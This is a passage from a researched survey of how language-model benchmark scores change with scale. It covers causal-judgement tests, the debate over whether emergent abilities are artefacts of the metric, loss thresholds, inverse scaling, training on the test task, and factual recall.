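Zhou and colleagues, cited by Pawitan and Holmes, found that by 2024 GPT-4 did about as well as people or better on 17 of the 23 tasks. Larger models also tended to do better across the collection. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed BIG-Bench Hard results from a public leaderboard and found that statistical methods meant to identify separate abilities mostly recovered the models' size instead. A single task could still have a flat curve despite this general tendency.

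### What the causal-judgement test measures

The 2022 classification had labelled causal judgement, among other tasks, emergent with PaLM. The BIG-Bench Hard version has 187 short stories, each followed by a yes/no question. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) counts 141 questions about what caused an outcome and 46 about whether someone acted intentionally. The original BIG-Bench set had 190 stories from 30 research papers, and the answer key records how most participants in those papers' experiments responded.

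One story describes a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Either wire alone does no harm. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, while the red wire is supposed to stay in another part of the machine. One day both wires touch it, and the machine short-circuits. The question is whether the black wire caused the short circuit, and the answer marked correct is "no".

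Both wires were necessary for the short circuit, so they are equal by a purely logical test. But only the red wire was out of place, and people tend to attribute an outcome to whatever was abnormal, as with Ben's forbidden lantern in the first section.

The average person scored 69.6% on the test, according to figures from Suzgun and colleagues cited by Zhang and colleagues. The low score comes largely from how the answer key treats disagreement. If 51% of participants say yes and 49% say no, the key records "yes", as it would for a unanimous vote. If the people tested resembled the original participants and gave their own opinions, they would match the key, on average, as often as a randomly chosen participant agreed with the majority. A score of 69.6% would then mean that a typical question split people about 70 to 30.

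A model that predicted the majority view every time could still score 100%, but some majorities are unstable. Suppose 55% of the public would answer "yes" to a question. An experiment with 51 participants would still produce a majority for "no" about 24% of the time. A model that answered "yes", in line with the wider public, would then be marked wrong.

The test also contains some faulty items. When Zhang and colleagues prepared their own dataset from it, they removed 54 of the 187 stories. Most were the ones with questions about intention, but some were duplicates or lacked necessary information. One question is about who set off a motion detector that the story never mentions. For all these reasons, a score well below 100% is not clear evidence of poor causal reasoning. A score above 69.6% shows only that the model picks the majority answer more often than the average person does, not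 that it understands causes better.

### A plateau that chains did not lift

Later models clearly beat chance on this test. When the models gave direct answers, Pawitan and Holmes measured scores of 67% for GPT-4o, 71% for GPT-4-turbo and 68% for Mistral Large 2. Sampling error could easily explain the differences between the three models.

The next table shows scores from Zhang and colleagues, averaged over ten runs. They tried three standard approaches: asking the question normally, adding an instruction to think step by step, and showing three examples with written chains of reasoning. The last column gives the scores for their own procedure, which applies psychological and philosophical theories of causation.

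| Model (scores in %) | Unaided | Told to think step by step | Shown three chains | Theory-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69.0 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.8 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.7 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4 | 66.8 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 75.5 |

Across the six models, the instruction to think step by step lowered the average score by 0.8 points, and the example chains lowered it by 0.5. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained a little from both, while most of the others lost. At least one published response from Claude in the unaided condition already contains numbered steps, so that condition didn't test only immediate answers and could hide some benefit from chains. But the direct answers that Pawitan and Holmes collected were no worse, which suggests that any hidden benefit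 is small.

Asking the models to think again did not help in their experiment either. After the prompt "Please think again carefully", GPT-4o kept 83% of its causal-judgement answers, GPT-4-turbo kept 39% and Mistral Large 2 kept 13%. The second answers from GPT-4-turbo and Mistral were less accurate than the first.

One of Claude's published chains shows that a model can reason carefully and still miss the expected answer. In the story, a garden owner tells two gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one fertiliser, because mixing chemicals can damage plants. Alex mistakenly tells Benni that the fertiliser is in the green can. The can contains a different chemical, and the plants that receive both dry out. Claude listed these events correctly, noted that the plants would have survived without Benni's action, and concluded that he caused the damage. The expected answer was that he did not.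 Claude's chain had no missing step, but it applied a logical standard for "cause", whereas most participants seem to have excused Benni because he was following instructions.

The theory-guided procedure specifies the standard the model should apply. The model lists the events in the story in the order they happened, then judges whether each was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm, and whether it was a deliberate act with a foreseeable bad result. It also applies a formal definition of an *actual cause* by checking whether changing the event would have changed the outcome if certain other facts had stayed the same.

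The last condition deals with cases such as two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw was not necessary. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have stayed intact without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as an actual cause.

Finally, fixed rules turn these judgements into an answer. When several events were jointly needed, an event counts as the cause if it broke a norm or was a deliberate act of the kind just described. Otherwise it counts only if its timing makes it more responsible than all the others. In the short-circuit story, the black wire broke no norm and touched the battery at the same moment as the red one, so the rules give "no" for the black wire, though they would give "yes" for the red.

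With this procedure, GPT-4 scored 75.5%, up from 66.8% unaided, or about 16 more correct answers. The whole gain came from the questions about causes, where its score rose from 62.5% to 74.6%. Its score on questions about intention fell slightly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested parts of the procedure on 1,093 stories, most of which GPT-4o had adapted from the originals. GPT-4 scored 63.8% unaided. It could identify the events in the stories well enough, but listing them and judging their features raised its score only to 64.3%. Adding the fixed rules that people had written for combining this information raised it to 71.8%.

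It is uncertain how well the gain would carry over to new stories. The rules draw on the same field of psychology that supplied the stories, and the rewritten stories keep the originals' causal structure and answers. The reported significance tests don't measure how much the gain would vary with different questions. Of the 18 comparisons between the procedure and the standard approaches, 16 have a *p*-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible when a test compares ten pairs of runs (2/2¹⁰). The tests therefore seem to show that the gain recurs when a model answers the same 187 questions again.

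The two Qwen models are the closest thing here to a scaling curve, since they belong to one family and differ mainly in size. The unaided score was about 69% at both 32 and 72 billion parameters, while the theory-guided procedure added 3.7 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. With only two sizes and a margin of error of nearly seven points on each score, this comparison could have missed a modest benefit from scale.

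## 2022–2025: whether flat accuracy hides steady improvement

The scores so far count only whether an answer is right. A nearly correct answer scores the same as a completely wrong one, so models could improve for a long time before their scores moved. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this explains many of the flat stretches and sudden rises in published scaling curves.

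### Long answers scored all or nothing

Exact match, a common way to score written answers, gives credit only if every token is correct. If an answer has *L* tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*ᴸ. The table shows this probability for a ten-token answer.

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
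|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |

The first three scores would look flat near zero on a chart, although the average number of mistakes drops from five to three. Schaeffer and colleagues connect *p* to scale through the cross-entropy loss. A model with a loss of ℓ on a token gives the correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so if the loss falls smoothly as models grow, *p* rises smoothly too. They acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

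To test the argument, the researchers gave arithmetic problems to four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match scores on four- and five-digit answers seemed to jump with model size. When the researchers scored the same answers by the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, the models improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

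The researchers also created a jump on purpose. A family of small image-processing networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but the score rose suddenly when they counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the hand-labelled cases of emergence used one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. To tell whether the scoring caused the jumps, we would also need to know how often tasks without jumps used the same two scores.

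Wei and colleagues had already tried scores that give partial credit on three tasks with written answers, and the jumps remained. But in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, two of these scores, BLEU and ROUGE, fell sharply after a small rise in token errors. BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so it can give zero to a perfect three-word answer, which contains no four-word sequence. The jumps on the three tasks could therefore still come from the scoring. Wei and colleagues also object that, on problems with several steps, all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer can't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps would suddenly improve.

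The 2023 paper says some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and language models may still have real ones. In an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer went further and said the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The arithmetic results support the paper's narrower claim.

### Why the argument is weaker for yes/no questions

The answer to a causal-judgement question is a single token, "yes" or "no", so *L* is 1 and errors do not compound. Accuracy can still hide progress because it records only which option the model assigns the higher probability.

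Suppose a model answers a set of two-option questions, giving the correct option a probability of 90% on half of them and 10% on the other half. Its accuracy is 50%. A larger model raises the 10% to 45%. Its accuracy is still 50%, but it is now close to getting the other half right. The average Brier score, however, improves from 0.41 to 0.16. For a two-option question, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared on the tasks they examined.

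But the Brier score also improves when a model merely becomes less confident. A model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 90% averages 0.41. With a probability of 60%, it averages 0.26, although its picks are no more accurate.

The cross-entropy loss has the same weakness. Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA had shown emergent abilities, three with written answers and three multiple-choice. The loss on the correct answer improved on all six, even among models of up to about 27 billion parameters, whose scores stayed near chance. On the multiple-choice tasks, however, the wrong answers also became more probable.

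If the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" both rise from −5 to −3, each answer's probability rises from about 0.7% to about 5%, and the loss falls from 5 to 3 whichever answer is correct. The model has learned that these two words are more likely to come next, but it still assigns them equal probability, so its accuracy stays at 50%.

This can happen even if the evaluator rescales the two probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model gives 99% to an option chosen at random, the correct and wrong options both have an average log-probability of −2.31. If it gives that option 60%, both averages rise to −0.71. Wei and colleagues attribute their result to this effect, since larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities.

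The gap in probability between the correct and incorrect options is a more informative measure. On the three multiple-choice tasks, it opened only at around the scale where accuracy rose. Smaller models had therefore improved in some respects without getting better at choosing the right answer. The evidence is limited, as one of the three tasks has only 32 questions. Checking the causal-judgement test in the same way would require each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", which accuracy tables leave out.

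### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets.

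On eight datasets, including factual questions and everyday inferences, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam test C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths problems in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss had dropped to about 2.2, then climbed.

Models with the same loss had about the same score, even when one had many more parameters. On most tasks, scores plotted against training compute did not follow one curve across model sizes. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to chance on the four harder datasets.

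A loss threshold would explain why accuracy can stay flat at first and then rise as model size increases. If every model in a family sees the same amount of text, the larger ones reach a lower loss, and those too small to reach the threshold would all score at chance. A smaller model trained for longer can also reach the threshold, which may be one reason Chinchilla did better than Gopher on many tasks with nearly the same compute.

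Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from using accuracy as the metric. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option also started to rise at a similar loss. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors for all four options, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75. A model can score 0.75 without using the question by giving each option 25%, whereas always putting 100% on option A averages 1.5. The models beat 0.75 only after they had crossed the threshold.

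Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened with LaMDA. They calculated the score for random guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted, and concluded that only the largest LaMDA model beat it. But they had to guess how Schaeffer's team had scaled its Brier scores, so this reply is weaker than their own experiment.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and how they split it into tokens. They don't explain why the threshold lies there, and they warn that larger models may not reveal new thresholds. Their 12 datasets include no test of causal judgement, so a flat curve on such a test could mean either that the models haven't crossed a threshold or that none exists.

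Later reviews have not settled the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is still contested whether abilities emerge suddenly.

### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tasks, larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. If even larger models improve again, the curve is U-shaped. One explanation is that these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that resembles the intended one but leads to the wrong answer.

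A model that has learned nothing about fire answers the question *Which of these does a fire not need, oxygen or moonlight?* at random. A better model has learned that fires need oxygen but may miss the "not" and choose oxygen. A still better model accounts for the "not" and chooses moonlight.

Let *k* be the share of such questions for which a model knows the underlying fact, and *n* the share of those on which it takes account of the "not". If it guesses when it doesn't know the fact, its score is (1 − *k*)/2 + *kn*. A small model with *k* = 10% and *n* = 10% scores 46%. A medium-sized model with *k* = 80% and *n* = 20% scores 26%, well below chance. A large model with *k* = 95% and *n* = 95% scores 93%. If *n* stayed at 50%, the score would be 50% for every value of *k*, and the curve would be flat at chance even as the models learned more facts.

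Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, used the distractor account to explain results on 11 tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest had tested models of up to 280 billion parameters. With PaLM 540B added, scores still fell with scale on four tasks, followed a U-shaped curve on six, and rose on one. Putting one solved example in the prompt, or asking for a chain of thought, reduced the inverse scaling further. A solved example can show the model which of the two tasks to do. A chain of thought lets it write down what a fire needs before picking the other option.

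Imitating common mistakes can have a similar effect. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong, larger GPT-3 models repeated human falsehoods more often than smaller ones. Yet Wei and colleagues report that on a multiple-choice version, the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 points above chance, while smaller Gopher models did no better than guessing. GPT-3 did poorly partly because the test's designers deliberately chose questions it got wrong.

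### The same preparation for every model

A model may also score at chance because its training included few questions of the type being tested. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that some developers add question-and-answer material to pretraining, or choose their training text by checking which mixture gives better test scores. Either method can improve a model's score even if the test's own questions are not in the training data.

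The researchers compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat earlier ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. This narrowed the gap between newer and older models to about half a point on each test.

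The extra training also changed the shape of the curves. The next table shows its effect on MMLU scores for the older models, which had probably received less training of this kind before. The last column gives the share of the variation in scores explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute.

| Practice questions | Training compute at which scores leave chance (FLOP) | Variation explained by a straight line |
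|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

After 64,000 practice questions, the models needed only about 1/23 as much pretraining compute to rise above chance. There was still a threshold, but it was so low that little of the flat part of the curve remained.

Before the extra training, every model in the openly available Pythia family scored at chance on MMLU, so scale seemed to make no difference. After it, the family's scores rose with compute, much as those of two stronger families, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, did. The larger Pythia models had gained something from pretraining that their earlier scores did not reflect.

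Part of the difficulty was the question format. MMLU normally lists four lettered options, and the model chooses a letter. A cloze evaluation leaves out the list and compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. With cloze scoring, MMLU scores rose more smoothly with scale, and newer models no longer had a clear lead. HellaSwag, a test of everyday inferences, and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the coloured-grid puzzles mentioned earlier, normally use cloze scoring. When the researchers rewrote both with lettered options, newer models pulled ahead by 11 to 12 points.

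The Brier score, by contrast, did not remove the jump on MMLU, which agrees with Du and colleagues' findings. Practice and question format explain more of the flat stretch there than the choice between accuracy and a continuous score.

A model that practises on 600,000 maths problems may learn mathematics as well as the test format, so the GSM8K result doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The MMLU result is stronger evidence of hidden ability because the practice questions came from other tests and amounted to only about 30 million tokens. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that training on the test task also affects five other tests, including BIG-Bench Hard, which is another reason not to attribute the whole difference between developers' models on that collection to scale.

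### Forecasting from a flat stretch

Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) of the research institute Epoch AI extrapolated scores over a tenfold increase in training compute. His forecasts of the average BIG-Bench Hard score were off by about 6 points, compared with about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

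Lourie and colleagues, who found predictable improvement on only 39% of tasks, also show how much a forecast can depend on the experimental set-up. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. HellaSwag scores followed the same curve for both groups when the models' loss was measured on C4, but the C4-trained models seemed to do much better at a given loss when it was measured on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in one earlier study but improved steadily in another, which used more answer options and differed in other details.

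A more optimistic result comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from training compute *C* with the formula

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

where *A* and α are constants fitted separately for each test. *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Across 12 tests, the average error was about 2 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K.

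They fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore works only after the flat stretch ends. To see why, suppose that on a hypothetical yes/no test, each tenfold increase in compute halves −log *Q*.

| Training compute | Rescaled accuracy *Q* | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.01% | 50.0% |
| 10 units | 1% | 50.5% |
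| 100 units | 10% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 units | 32% | 65.8% |
| 10,000 units | 56% | 78.1% |
| 100,000 units | 75% | 87.5% |

One smooth formula produces the whole curve, but on a 187-question test, the first three scores would all fall within the range expected from guessing. A forecaster with only those three scores could not estimate *A* or α, or tell this task from one on which models will never beat chance.

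The formula also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows. In an appendix, Krajewski and colleagues give a version with a lower ceiling for tests with faulty or ambiguous questions. A forecast for causal judgement would need a similar ceiling, because that task's answer key includes disputed cases. None of the 12 tests covers causal judgement or causal inference, and one developer trained all the models in much the same way.

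Researchers may be able to detect improvement where accuracy looks flat by using many more questions or by measuring the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong options. They could also give small models some training on the task first, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with MMLU. This would let them forecast how larger models will do after the same training, but not how large a model must be to succeed from a prompt alone.

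## 2020–2026: model size and knowledge of facts

MMLU, an exam-style test, is the best-known case of knowledge scores staying at chance and then rising. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents the test's 15,908 questions, which cover 57 subjects, including history, law, medicine and mathematics. Each question has four options, so chance is 25%.

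### MMLU and TruthfulQA

GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 43.9%. With about 14,000 test questions, the 95% margin of error is only 0.7 points, so sampling error can't have hidden much improvement among the smaller models. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in the Gopher and Chinchilla models. Those with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Gopher scored 60%. In March 2022, the smaller Chinchilla scored 67.6%, already above the 63.4% that forecasters expected for June 2023.

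Wei and colleagues suggested that answering questions on so many subjects might require models of this size, unless the models can look things up. But the original MMLU results included a counterexample. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model with further training on other question-answering tests, scored 48.9%, and its 60-million-parameter version scored 29.3%. This fits the later finding that training on the test task changes the point at which scores rise above chance.

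An MMLU score also mixes recall with calculation. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could complete a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations, but it continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

Small models have since improved a great deal. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a preprint from the company Pine AI, Li (2026) describes 7-billion-parameter models from 2026 as matching 70-billion-parameter models from 2023 on MMLU. Across 30 openly available models, he finds that scores at a given size rose by 0.58 points a month, about 7 a year. Better training has therefore produced some of the gains that once required more parameters.

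Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested language models on *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that target common misconceptions. They asked GPT-3 models of different sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest answered only that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. On the multiple-choice version, no model from the four families they tested did significantly better than guessing.

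Of the 817 questions, 437 were left after the designers discarded drafts that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. This selection doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a 6-billion-parameter model from another family, GPT-Neo/J, scored 12 points lower than its 125-million-parameter relative. Larger models also did better on control questions that had the same wording but involved no misconception, so they had learned both the facts and the misconceptions better. The designers had not filtered the questions against Gopher, so size alone may not explain why the largest Gopher model beat chance when the largest GPT-3 did not.

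### How many facts a model can store

Recall should grow with model size because each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies to measure this limit. They generated the facts at random, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn.

A fact with *M* equally likely values takes log₂ *M* bits to store. Each person's birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so it takes about 16 bits. The birth city, university, subject of study and employer add about 31 bits. The city where the person works adds none because the employer determines it. The total is about 47 bits per person.

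The models could store about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters could therefore hold the details of roughly 40 million such people (2 billion bits divided by 47, with a small allowance for the names). A 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers believe is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain combined. They estimated the number of words in those sources but did not measure the information in them.

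The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit. When the training data contained seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Marking the useful text with a special token, as a web address might identify a reliable site, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. A model trained on ordinary web text may therefore fail to recall a rare fact even with plenty of unused capacity.

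### Why rare facts can give a flat curve

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how a fact's frequency in real training data affects whether models can recall it. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method is rough, since only about 60% of a sample of 300 documents contained relevant information, but accuracy still rose strongly with the number of matching documents. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around 10 matching documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

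To check whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves, the researchers measured how well people answered when they could read the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. The second model was much less accurate on sampled questions that originally had many matching documents, and both models did badly on those that had few.

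Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was slow. On questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, matching people or a strong specialised system would require a quadrillion parameters according to the paper's introduction, and more than a quintillion according to its main text. Neither figure is a dependable forecast, because even the lower one is over 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

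A straight line may also be a poor fit for recall of equally rare facts. For example, the odds of recalling such a fact might rise tenfold with each tenfold increase in model size and reach 1 to 1 at 10 trillion parameters.

| Parameters | Odds of recall | Share of such facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 billion | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 billion | 1 to 100 | 1% |
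| 1 trillion | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 10 trillion | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Scores on rare facts would be almost flat and near zero for models of 1 to 100 billion parameters. For more common facts, the whole curve shifts toward smaller models. Scores on a test that mixes common and rare facts can rise steadily as larger models learn progressively rarer facts.

Li built such a test from 1,400 questions about people, places, institutions and other subjects. He used six reference models of different sizes to sort the questions into seven groups. Each question went into the group for the smallest model that could answer it, and the seventh group holds the questions that none could answer. The table shows how much scores on each group rose with a tenfold increase in parameters, across 93 openly available models.

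| First reference model to answer | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 points |
| None | 2.2 points |

The first group improves little because most models already answer the questions correctly, and the last two because almost none do. The sorting partly produces this pattern. Li also discarded the candidate questions, about 15%, that a larger reference model got wrong after a smaller one had got them right, which favours rising curves. But most of the 93 models were not used in the sorting, so the pattern is not just an artefact.

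Whether a model knows a fact seems to depend more on how often texts state it than on how famous its subject is. Many texts mention a famous bridge, for example, but few give the year it opened. For the best-known institutions and places in Li's test, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

### Closed-book scores in 2026

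In a closed-book test, a model has to answer from its parameters, without documents or a search engine. Among models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added an average of 15.9 points on Li's test. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores, although he left out models that refused to answer unusually often or that later training had made worse.

Unlike MMLU scores, recall has not improved among models of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month at a fixed size, which is within the margin of error. He then compared developers' published scores on four other tests, excluding results obtained with search or other tools. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions.

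| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Monthly gain at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90.4% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 70.5% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 68.9% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52.0% | 1.99 points |

Small models have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. The SimpleQA trend agrees with Li's larger sample, though ten models are too few to estimate it precisely. A founding date can't be inferred from other knowledge, so a model still has to store it even when training methods improve.

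Li's results also agree with the storage experiments on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall, compared with 41% for the number in use. In Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiments, a mixture-of-experts model used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3.

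Among closed models, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4% on Li's test, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. The developers have not published these models' sizes. Li estimates the sizes from the scores, so the results can't be used as further evidence that larger models score higher.

Refusals also make the scores harder to compare. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 67.6% in 4.7 and 61.9% in 4.8. The later versions decline to answer more often, and on this test "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. Li attributes most of the drop to these refusals rather than to lost knowledge.

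Letting a model reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of results, but there were large exceptions. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points overall, and its score rose from 16.5% to 46.4% on the group of questions that only Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered. Some facts that seem to be missing when a model answers immediately are therefore stored but hard to retrieve. The benefit disappeared on the rarest group. Reasoning may help more where a question combines several facts, as in the sports and film tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which a later section covers.

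A model that is given relevant documents can read an answer instead of recalling it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most for rare facts, and questions with few matching documents in the training data became easier than those with many. A simple search program that supplied three Wikipedia paragraphs also improved accuracy at every level of rarity. An assistant with a search engine can therefore score well on facts that its underlying model can't recall at any available size.

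### Proverbs in four languages

Whether larger models do better on a knowledge test can depend on the language. In *ADAGE*, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) gave models a short everyday scenario and asked which of four proverbs fits it. In a Japanese example, a teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out, and the correct proverb is about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. They made tests in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic (an Ethiopian language) and used an existing five-option test for English.

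| Model (scores in %) | English | Japanese | Arabic | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18.4 | 22.0 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4 | 55.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.3 | 85.0 | 65.3 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0 | 86.0 | 70.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 57.4 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 77.8 | 77.0 | 58.1 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 79.8 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 28.9 |
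| Qwen 3 14B | 82.5 | 91.0 | 66.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 82.0 | 89.0 | 67.4 | 30.7 |
| *Chance* | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

In Arabic, Gemma 3 rose from chance to 70.1%. Qwen 3 leveled off well above chance, gaining less than two points between 8 and 32 billion parameters. In Amharic, Qwen 3 stayed close to chance at every size.

Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that the models are limited by their weak Amharic, and that extra parameters help only once a model knows a language well enough. Their error counts support this. In Arabic, wrong answers tended to be proverbs with a related meaning, while in Amharic they were spread almost evenly over the three wrong options, as they would be if the models were guessing. Training data also mattered in Arabic, where Aya Expanse 8B beat the older Aya 8B by 9 points at the same size.

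Gemma 3's score on Amharic rose with every increase in model size, from 24.0% to 41.3%, so the researchers' description of the effect of size as negligible is too strong for these models. The number of models that beat chance depends on whether the 716 questions are treated as independent. If they are, the 95% margin around chance reaches about 28%, and eight of the 14 models tested exceed it. But the test uses only about 73 proverbs, each with roughly ten scenarios. If a model always got all the scenarios for a proverb right or all of them wrong, the margin would reach about 35%, and only the two largest Gemma models would exceed it.

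The Amharic questions are also less reliable than the others. A language model wrote the scenarios, and other models acting as judges flagged 37.6% of the Amharic test items for low ratings or disagreement. But removing the flagged items changed the top five models' scores by at most 1.3 points, so poor items are unlikely to explain the low scores.

### Impossible and improbable events

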